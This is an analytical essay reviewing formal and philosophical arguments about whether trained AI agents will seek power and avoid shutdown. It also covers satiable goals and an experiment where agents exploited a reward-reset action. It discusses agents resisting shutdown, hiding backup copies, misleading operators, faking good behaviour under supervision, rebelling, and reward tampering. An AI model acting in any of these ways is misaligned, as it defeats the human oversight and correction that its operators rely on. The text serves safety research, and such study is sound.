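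The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always shuts down, because no change of parameter can redirect it. The theorem's predictions also depend on what a rule chooses among. If the careless agent flipped a coin between its two first moves rather than choosing an ending, it would not tend to go to the hub. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If only one of the player's five possible first moves avoided death, a rule retargetable over first moves would choose one of the four deadly moves under most parameter settings. The theorem predicts survival only if the rule is retargetable over later outcomes.

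### From retargetable rules to learning algorithms

A training procedure can serve as the decision rule, with the reward function as its parameter and the trained agent's behaviour as its output. Turner and Tadepalli prove one simple case, in which a learning program tries the five first moves, estimates the reward of each, and adopts the one with the highest estimate. For any given move, the reward functions in each orbit that make the program more likely to learn one of the other four moves outnumber those that make it more likely to learn the given move by at least four to one.

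They then ask whether an agent would leave the first room of the temple. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it. An agent that could reach any possible screen and chose the one with the highest reward would therefore leave the room under most reward functions. Within each orbit, the ratio of reward functions under which it leaves to those under which it stays is at least the number of outside screens divided by the number of inside ones, rounded down.

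Real learning algorithms may fall far short of this. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a well-known algorithm for learning Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any reward function of the type they consider, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. They also imagine an agent rewarded only for staying in the opening state, which any reasonable algorithm will learn to do. If the reward moves to the end of the game, only an algorithm good enough to complete the game can obtain it.

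From this, Turner and Tadepalli argue that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful partly because people can direct it to many different tasks. They infer that sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. The argument about capability is plausible, but they call the step from rewards to goals speculation. That step assumes that changing the reward during training changes the goal that the trained agent pursues. They warn that training on a reward doesn't ensure that the agent will try to maximise that reward in new situations.

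### Goals compatible with training

Another way to connect the theorems to training is to ask which goals could explain what the agent learned. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns a reward function during training, which may differ from the one its designers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's action is optimal in each state it visited during training.

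One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent's behavior fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When the coin is placed somewhere else, an agent that learned the second goal ignores the coin and runs to the end.

For an example closer to the shutdown problem, suppose an agent trains in a building with a loading bay and a storeroom and always goes to the loading bay. A goal compatible with this training must reward the loading bay more than the storeroom. If the agent has never encountered the states in the shutdown-and-hub map, a compatible goal can assign them any rewards. Designers then put the agent in the map's start state, where it can choose shutdown or the hub.

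Krakovna and Kramar treat shutdown differently from Turner and colleagues. The agent visits the shutdown state once, collects its reward once, and earns nothing afterwards. A recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can keep returning to, can pay again and again. To compare the two, they add up the visits to a state, with each visit discounted by its delay after the next step. One visit to shutdown at the next step counts as 1. An agent that goes through the hub to A and stays there has a total of

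$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The total exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5, and the proof requires this.

If shutdown is optimal at $\gamma=0.9$, its reward must be at least nine times that of A. Swapping the two rewards puts the larger one on the state where the agent collects reward for longer, so the agent now avoids shutdown. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of B or C has the same effect. In general, each goal in the training-compatible set can be grouped with the permutations of its rewards that also belong to the set. If $n$ recurrent states meet the condition, at least $n$ times as many goals in each group lead the agent to avoid shutdown as lead it to accept. Leaving ties aside, the share that lead it to avoid shutdown is at least $n/(n+1)$, which is three-quarters in the example and would be 99% with 99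 suitable recurrent states.

### The assumptions behind the shutdown result

The result depends heavily on the agent earning the shutdown reward only once. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that keeps earning the shutdown reward prefers shutdown with probability 0.275, as calculated above. If it earns that reward only once, the probability falls to about 1 in 14,600. Which version is appropriate depends on the goal. An agent that values having finished its job might reasonably keep earning reward for that after shutdown, and the step of delay at the hub could then break the proof as it did before.

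The result also requires rewards that are never negative. If every state had a reward of −1, shutting down would give the agent −1 and staying in A would give it −9 on the same scale, so the agent would shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The shutdown state must also be new. If the agent had accepted shutdown during training and its learned goal treated the new shutdown as the same state, the training data would constrain that state's reward. The swaps might then produce goals that no longer fit the training data.

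Their proof appears to need one more condition. They state that permuting the rewards of unvisited states always keeps a goal compatible with training, because it doesn't change the rewards that the agent received. But the agent may have chosen not to enter an unvisited state. Suppose the building in the example had a door to the hub that the agent never used. Moving a very large reward to A would make walking past that door a mistake, and the new goal would no longer explain the agent's behaviour. The argument works if the agent couldn't reach the new states during training, as when designers later move it to a separate environment.

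The theorem counts goals, so using it to make predictions requires a further assumption. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Strictly, this makes sense only if rewards have a limited range. Otherwise, multiplying every reward by ten always gives another compatible goal, so the set is unbounded. It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that a goal and its permuted versions within the set are equally likely to emerge from training.

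That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A learning algorithm might prefer simple goals, or goals that resemble the training task, and agents with these goals might accept shutdown more or less often than agents with the permuted versions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect more power-seeking. A capable agent with a misaligned goal could behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Training would then reward the good behaviour and strengthen the misaligned goal that produced it.

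## What the theorems imply about advanced AI

A theorem about shutdown in a small map doesn't support a forecast that AI systems will take control from people without several further assumptions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets these out as six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and they will understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
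2. People will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
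6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. His version of the thesis is that a system that plans strategically towards a flawed objective will, by default, also seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. An AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns might supply only one of them in certain storms. That could do serious harm but would not threaten humanity. The danger is much greater if the system also breaks into other computers to improve its planning, or resists attempts to take it off the grid.

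Carlsmith treats this link as an empirical claim that could be false. The grid system might plan skilfully for its one town without ever considering how to gain influence, particularly if its training penalised plans to do so. He doubts this would be easy to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful according to its own model of the world. As early evidence for the link, he cites an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek. The players earned reward only for staying hidden or seeing their opponents, yet they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. However, the environment was simple, and nobody was trying to train that behaviour out.

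### How much power an agent would pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such arguments tend to run together:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

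Carlsmith's conclusion requires the last of these, but most arguments for instrumental convergence support only the first. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks control of the world, partly, he thinks, because most people find the prospect unappealing.

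Carlsmith also discusses human restraint, but attributes more of it to how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable AI system might find many kinds of power that easy to get. Picking up the cheque hurts nobody, however. The bank robbery would also be easy, but Thorstad's other values stop him. Whether an AI system would hold back in such a case depends on whether it has values of that kind.

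A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad argues that catastrophe requires a far larger error. The agent must either give much too little weight to humans losing control or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss.

He accepts that training can produce flawed goals. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. But he argues that examples like this rely on very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

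This exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model can state the right judgement, which rules out the crudest kind of misunderstanding. But a system with a dangerous goal would have reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad himself notes that such a system would not reveal its plans. A later section covers what language models do when they have the means to act.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

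The theorems were supposed to provide firmer support than examples like these. Thorstad's first objection is that they concern the wrong behaviour. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, in the sense described in the previous section. In an argument like Carlsmith's, that result is a reply to people who say they could switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, but it does not show that any system would try to disempower people.

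Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad finds little argument for this in their paper. An agent that wants to keep its options open might do better with humans around, since they make new choices possible. High POWER also means only that an agent is well placed to achieve a range of goals, and its actual goal might be harmless, such as saving the whales.

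A defender can fill part of this gap by pointing to the kind of agent that developers want. Carlsmith argues that much valuable work, such as running experiments or building a business, requires systems that choose actions by predicting their results. Training for such work selects competent agents, and probably agents whose goals take a long time to achieve. Such an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue its goals once it is shut down. Since humans can shut it down, it also has a reason to limit what they can do.

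This connects shutdown to human power, but it doesn't establish how much power people would lose. An agent could protect a project by hiding a backup copy or by misleading one operator for an afternoon. Either would be a serious failure, and many such failures could add up to the damage in premise 4, but neither comes close to what premise 5 describes. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares goes further, but only by assuming that the agent cares little about the regions where people live compared with what it gains elsewhere. Thorstad wants someone to defend that assumption.

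### The Dreamland problem

In his next objection, Thorstad uses the theorems' own method to reach a reassuring conclusion. He imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with a large set of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the set. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If we add Dreamland to the map with the hub, and give it 97 states where the agent can stay permanently, the agent has 100 such states, including A, B and C beyond the hub. If they all have different rewards, the largest reward is in Dreamland in 97% of the possible arrangements, and in those an agent that maximises average reward goes there. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would choose Dreamland.

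Thorstad offers defenders two responses. They can accept the result, but then the threat is easy to remove, because designers only have to build a Dreamland and teach agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and would value them as it values a single shutdown state. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second response, but it undermines the original argument. If adding 96 states doesn't matter to the agent, the number of states beyond the hub may not matter either.

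The better reply for defenders is to accept that last point and stop treating all arrangements of rewards as equally likely. Training on real tasks probably produces goals about things like working software or satisfied customers. An agent with such a goal would have no preference among Dreamland's 97 ways of counting sheep, but it would care whether it had a large computing budget or none. If every Dreamland state has the same reward, the map again has four distinct endings, and the hub is again the better choice in three-quarters of the arrangements.

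That figure depends on the agent caring about the differences among A, B and C. If it also saw those as equivalent, there would be only two distinct endings and the split would be even. The differences an agent cares about depend on its training, so we cannot work them out from the map alone.

### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's most basic objection is that we cannot infer how a particular agent will behave from facts about rearranged goals. He uses a map from Turner and colleagues in which the agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can move back and forth between those two. It can also stay in either of the two on the right, but in only one of the two on the left. He gives the eight states rewards of (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The zeros belong to the start and the two entrances, which the agent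 only passes through.

| | Original rewards | Swap shutdown with a right-hand state | Swap shutdown with a left-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two states in the left room | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Two states in the right room | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Best choice for average reward | Shut down | Right room | Left room |

There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight numbers to the eight states. An agent that maximises average reward should shut down in 321 of them and avoid shutdown in 1,210, and the remaining 149 are ties. (Thorstad says the theorem covers shutdown here at every discount rate, but the rooms' lasting rewards arrive one step late, as in the earlier example, so the guarantee is only for average reward.)

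The agent with the original rewards shuts down however lopsided that count is, because it maximises its own rewards and not the other 1,679 arrangements. Those arrangements matter only if training could easily have given the agent one of them instead. Thorstad compares this with his own values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided that by luck. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of things he could do to her, most arrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

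This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability, but it is less convincing when training provides little information about the outcomes in question. Thorstad's upbringing gave him plenty of guidance about robbery, but Krakovna and Kramar consider states that an agent never encountered in training, so many versions of its goal are consistent with what it learned. Even then, an intelligent learner might extend its values sensibly to new cases, much as someone who has never heard of blackmail can see that it is wrong.

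Defenders can also argue that a modest tendency is dangerous if developers deploy many systems. Suppose training gives a system a dangerous goal 1% of the time. Among 100 independently trained systems, the chance that at least one has such a goal is 63%. A million copies of a single model would not raise the chance this way, because they would probably share the same goal. The 1% is hypothetical, and the theorems do not provide a real figure.

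### Random desires and weak biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent, named Sia, has desires drawn at random, which grants the defenders something that Thorstad disputes. Gallow then asks what Sia would be likely to do. He gives each way the world could turn out a number that measures how much she wants it. Each number has the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. The numbers are independent, so knowing how much Sia wants one outcome doesn't help predict how much she wants another. Outcomes include her own choices, so she might want to reach the same result by one route and not by another.

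In a single decision between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases, all in more complicated decisions.

She is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each guarantee one outcome, and a third is a coin flip between two other outcomes. If her desires all come from the same bell curve, she chooses the coin flip with probability 0.30 and each guaranteed option with probability 0.35. An uncertain option averages several outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best available (or the worst). The effect is limited. Even if the third option spread its chances across 100 outcomes, she would still choose it about 25% of the time.

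In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps her present desires, she can later take whichever of two prizes she prefers, but if she changes them, her new desires will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one, so she keeps them with probability two-thirds. This agrees with Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

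Finally, she favours choices that lead to more choices later. If she is offered one prize on each of five days, and taking a prize ends the game, she takes the first only one time in five, because it has to beat the best of the other four.

Gallow shows that a bias towards later choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives and the game has another round, she faces the same choice again. With only one round, she is equally likely to play or not. With a possible second round, she plays the first with probability 0.64, again assuming that her desires for all the endings come from the same bell curve. Random desires do not, on average, make death worse than any other outcome, so the chance of another choice makes her more likely to play.

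Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe. Trying to kill everyone could leave more to chance than sparing them, because people would respond unpredictably, and a world without other agents might offer Sia fewer choices. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

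The obvious assumption to challenge is that Sia's desires are random. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted for discussion, agrees that this is the place to object and asks critics which distribution he should use instead. Trained agents probably have more orderly desires than Sia. An agent that wants to prove theorems would value most futures with more proofs above most futures with fewer, and extra computers would help it as long as there were theorems left to prove. But orderly desires can also give an agent reason not to acquire resources. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and acquiring resources would delay the delivery.

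In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid choosing a distribution by arguing that human override is a disadvantage to any agent with a settled goal that takes time to achieve (a later section examines this argument). Clark concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an effect as well as its direction.

### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees that existing arguments fall short, and tries to state precisely what is true in the claim about power. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are chosen at random. The agent may have any goals, as long as it is not indifferent to everything. His only assumption about how likely different goals are is that swapping the values a goal assigns to outcomes gives an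 equally likely goal.

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Weak convergence means that a random agent choosing between two options is at least as likely to choose the one that gives it more power. Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose that option than the other, and under absolute convergence, it chooses that option with probability 1. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, and one range can be wider than another in several ways. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

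| How the more powerful option compares with the other | Strongest convergence that holds |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| It extends the other's range in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers a copy of the other's range with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| It extends such a copy in every direction | Strict |

The conditions in the first two rows involve no relabelling, which makes them hard to satisfy, because real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney still thinks they are useful idealisations. Extra money or computing power, for instance, comes close to giving an agent new options without removing any.

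Tarsney also concludes that survival is usually a convergent goal. This seems to contradict Gallow, but the two describe outcomes differently, and each conclusion follows from its assumptions. Tarsney assumes, with some idealisation, that a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival only adds to the results it can get. For Gallow, being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and Sia might prefer either. Tarsney's description suits an agent that cares only about results outside itself, and training that rewards completed tasks might well produce such an agent.

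### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney then proves that no measure can rank every pair of options by power and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with the remaining nine equally likely.

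| Agent's goal | Value of removing one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is happy with almost anything wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. No sense of "power" in which one option gives more of it would predict both choices. Which choice is more common depends on which kind of goal is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions do not determine that.

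An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better than that, whatever the agent wants. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about superhuman agents with a real chance of dominating the world than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power carries large risks.

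Even when every agent would like absolute power, how much risk it accepts to get it depends on its goal. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which leaves all ten outcomes equally likely, or try to take absolute power. If it succeeds, it gets its best outcome, and if it fails, it gets its worst. The hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 10%, because doing nothing is worth only 0.1 to it. The easy-to-please agent should try only if its chance is above 90%. If the values of the ten outcomes are instead independent random numbers between 0 and 1, half of all agents would try if their chance of success were 50%.

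Tarsney points out two further gaps. An agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, so no kind of power is certain to attract every agent. An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. If everyone in a group of friends will accept whatever pizza toppings anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another. An argument that AI will lead to catastrophe has to show that AI systems and humans would be in that position.

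None of these results gives the probability that a real system will seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will do so would be more than enough to worry about. This is a reasonable judgement about the stakes, but he does not claim to have derived the figure.

### Disputes about models and disputes about training

These writers mostly accept the central proofs. Many of their formal disagreements come from different choices about what to model. Whether survival is a convergent goal depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes, and whether Dreamland attracts agents depends on whether its states count as different. More mathematics can show what follows from each choice, but not which choice describes a trained AI system.

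Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree mostly about training. They differ over how hard it will be to give capable agents goals that never lead to unintended power-seeking, and over how badly those goals could go wrong. A proof that power helps with most goals cannot settle either question. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, and he is unsure whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies will be difficult.

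Researchers could test part of this directly by training several systems on the same tasks from different random starting weights, then letting each one accept or avoid shutdown in situations its training did not cover. If training does not determine the relevant goals, as the argument from permutations assumes, the systems should respond differently. If nearly all of them respond alike, counting permutations is a poor guide to what training produces, and the important question is which response they share.

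## Goals that can be satisfied and limits on optimisation

Tarsney's easy-to-please agent needs much better odds than his hard-to-please one before it will try for absolute power, although the two differ only in how they value outcomes. A designer with some control over an agent's goal might therefore reduce power-seeking by choosing a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another approach is to keep the goal and limit how hard the agent optimises for it.

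### How much more is worth

The table shows, for each of four goals, how much 10 more units of a resource are worth to an agent that has 10 units and to one that has 1,000. Each goal has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Goal | Value of a stock of $x$ | Ten more, from 10 | Ten more, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | $\ln x$ | 0.693 | 0.010 |
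| Threshold at 15 | 1 if $x \ge 15$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set point at 20 | $-\lvert x-20\rvert$ | 10 | −10 |

The logarithmic figures are $\ln(20/10)$ and $\ln(1010/1000)$. An agent with this goal soon gets little value from small gains, but large gains remain valuable. Doubling its stock is worth 0.693 however much it has, and going from 1,000 units to a million is worth 6.9. The value of a saturating goal, such as $1-e^{-x/10}$, cannot exceed 1. With 20 units, the agent already has a value of 0.865, so further resources could add no more than 0.135. The threshold goal gives the agent no reason to go beyond 15 units, and under the set-point goal, going beyond 20 reduces the value.

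Even a logarithmic goal changes which risks an agent will take. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. If it turned out to be misaligned, people could often pay it not to rebel. Suppose a payment would bring its stock to 20 units, while a rebellion would leave it with a million units if it succeeded and 1 unit if it failed. A system with a linear goal should rebel if its chance of success is above about 1 in 53,000, whereas one with a logarithmic goal should rebel only if the chance is above about 22%.

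The offer stops working once a system is nearly certain to win. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the offer would prevent the early, failed rebellions that might have warned people. The reply was that a system that revealed its misalignment in exchange for payment would also warn people, without the damage. That seems right as long as people believe the system and act on what it reveals.

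### Reward for reducing a drive

Animals offer a working example of set-point goals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as temperature and glucose, each with a set point. The drive $D$ measures how far the whole state is from its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

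$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal, and more so the hungrier it is. In their simulation of thirst, the agent stops drinking at the set point because more water would move it away from that point, which counts as a punishment.

The rewards over an episode of $T$ steps have a simple sum, because each intermediate drive appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

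$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0.$$

The inequality holds because the drive is a distance, which cannot be negative. Suppose the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.25, back up to 0.5, and then to 0. The rewards are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.5, which total 0.75, the same as if the drive had gone straight to 0. The agent therefore gains nothing by getting hungry again in order to eat again, and however much it eats, its total reward cannot exceed its initial drive.

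This sum depends only on the start and end states. An agent that doesn't discount could pass through a life-threatening state without lowering the sum, as long as it came back. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with a discount rate below 1, the policy that maximises reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. Discounting makes it worthwhile to reach the set point early and stay near it.

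The proof holds only if the animal correctly judges, on average, what an outcome will do to its body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. An artificial agent may have easier ways to get the reward without meeting the need.

### A bounded reward that agents still exploited

Metoyer (2026) tested whether the bound on such a reward protects it from exploitation in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The main task was DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns a reward of up to 1, which decreases the longer the agent takes.

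Metoyer added three needs, which the agent relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75, and an episode can yield at most 0.75 in extra reward for relieving the needs. The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each setting had 20 training runs of 2 million steps, each from a different random start.

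The experiment separates two exploits. In farming, the agent repeats something in the world that relieves a need, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. In wireheading, it tampers with its own reward signal. Metoyer made wireheading possible by changing an action that normally does nothing so that it reset all three needs to zero.

| Task and settings | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with the reset |
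|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, growth 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

(Growth is how much each need rises per step. Normalisation here rescales the learning signal within each small batch of training data.)

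In total, agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the reset ended their episodes with their needs relieved but usually left the door shut. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they pressed the reset less often than a random policy would. Metoyer therefore prefers to describe the result as PPO failing to learn the task rather than learning to tamper.

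The cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, but the trained agents abandoned it anyway. They earned about 0.7, and an episode that doesn't solve the task earns at most 0.75. An ideal agent would have solved it, because on each of 200 DoorKey layouts Metoyer found a route to the goal that uses the reset once or twice and earns at least 1.46.

Metoyer's untested explanation is that a nearly random agent presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available 0.75. The frequent small rewards for relief may then outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal.

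The extra reward helped without the reset but did harm with it. In DoorKey with normalisation, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs at growth 1/160 raised this to 20, but also adding the reset, which let the agent fill the satisfaction signal by itself, lowered it to 1.

The agents solved the task again when each press carried a large enough penalty. They solved it in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successful runs at 0.1.

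Farming depended more on the details. In DoorKey with normalisation and no reset, it occurred in 0 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. It never occurred in DoorKey without normalisation, and in KeyCorridor the agents tried it early in training but almost all stopped. Farming also didn't benefit the agents. Those that farmed at the fastest growth rate, 1/20, relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum, and their extra reward was less than −1 per episode.

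Metoyer tested two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. The experiments didn't vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed almost random. But Metoyer recorded the predictions in advance and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, so selective reporting is less of a worry.

None of these agents sought power, so the experiment isn't direct evidence of whether a satisfied agent would stop seeking it. It is relevant to the method because a designer who uses satiation to restrain an agent needs the signal to stay connected to the task, and a cap on the reward didn't ensure this.

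### The value of being more certain

Satiable goals have a deeper problem, which would remain even if the signal worked perfectly, because an agent can still gain from resources that make success more likely. Suppose its goal is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and further success adds nothing. If more computers, guards or measuring instruments would raise its chance of success from 0.990 to 0.999, they would add 0.009 to its expected utility. The agent will acquire them if it loses less utility than that in doing so.

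Bostrom's agent has a modest goal but places no limit on the means it uses to achieve it. It keeps checking its 32 paperclips to reduce its remaining uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty might come from people, so the easiest way to reduce it might be to restrict what they can do.

A set point can create the same incentive, because the agent has to maintain it despite future disturbances. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learns to raise its temperature when a cue signals a cooling injection. An artificial agent with a set point would likewise benefit from preparing for disturbances, for example by acquiring reserves, backups and control over its surroundings.

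However, the gains are small and their total is limited. Raising the chance from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009, and complete certainty adds only 0.01 to the original 0.990. The agent therefore has no reason to choose a plan that loses it more than 0.01, no matter how much power the plan brings. An agent with a linear goal has no such limit, because a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed loss.

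Delay can deter an agent from optimising further. In the example with the hub and shutdown, suppose the agent has finished a job and is 99.0% sure it did it correctly. Shutdown then has a reward of 0.990. Going through the hub to A lets the agent check its work, so A has a reward of 0.999, but the agent gets there one step later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, shutdown is worth 8.91 and the hub 8.09, so the agent shuts down. It goes to the hub only if $\gamma$ is above 0.991. A patient agent would therefore keep checking when an impatient one would stop, and developers will probably want patient agents for long projects.

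### Costs, targets and thresholds

A direct response is to penalise the agent for effort, such as computing time, energy or the number of actions it takes. A penalty above 0.01 would stop the agent in the example from seeking more certainty. Diminishing marginal utility is not enough without a penalty, because it only shrinks the benefit of each further check, and the agent stops when that benefit falls below the penalty. One reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that diminishing marginal utility is needed to prevent AI systems from finishing a task and then using up the world's resources to make sure they had measured it correctly.

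The effort penalty also has to apply to the route the agent takes. Gaining power can take little effort, as when one short command gives a program access to thousands of computers. It is also hard to choose the right size for the penalty. In a simplified version of Metoyer's task, an optimal agent would stop pressing the reset once the penalty exceeded 0.0114. The trained agents still failed at 0.01 and succeeded at 0.1, with no values tested in between, and Metoyer's forecast for 0.1 was wrong. The next section covers penalties on power itself rather than effort.

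Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider making utility fall once the agent has enough. They point out that a utility function that merely flattens still rewards an agent for getting more. They propose

$$u = -\left\lvert\, \omega - \sum_{i} \gamma^i r_i \,\right\rvert,$$

where $\omega$ is the target and the sum is the agent's total discounted reward. Their example is an agent that gathers resources alongside others and should not take more than it needs. The formula works well there because the reward counts the resources themselves. If the reward counts paperclips instead, the agent avoids making too many paperclips but can still accumulate as many factories as it likes.

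A target may even increase the value of control. Suppose the target is 10 and the agent's plan is equally likely to yield 9 or 11. Its average utility is −1, and more precise equipment that guaranteed exactly 10 would raise this to 0. A designer could instead apply the formula to the average reward, which is already 10, so the agent would gain nothing from greater precision. But then a plan equally likely to yield 0 or 20 would also get the maximum utility of 0. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the first version when each individual outcome matters and the second when only the average over many episodes does.

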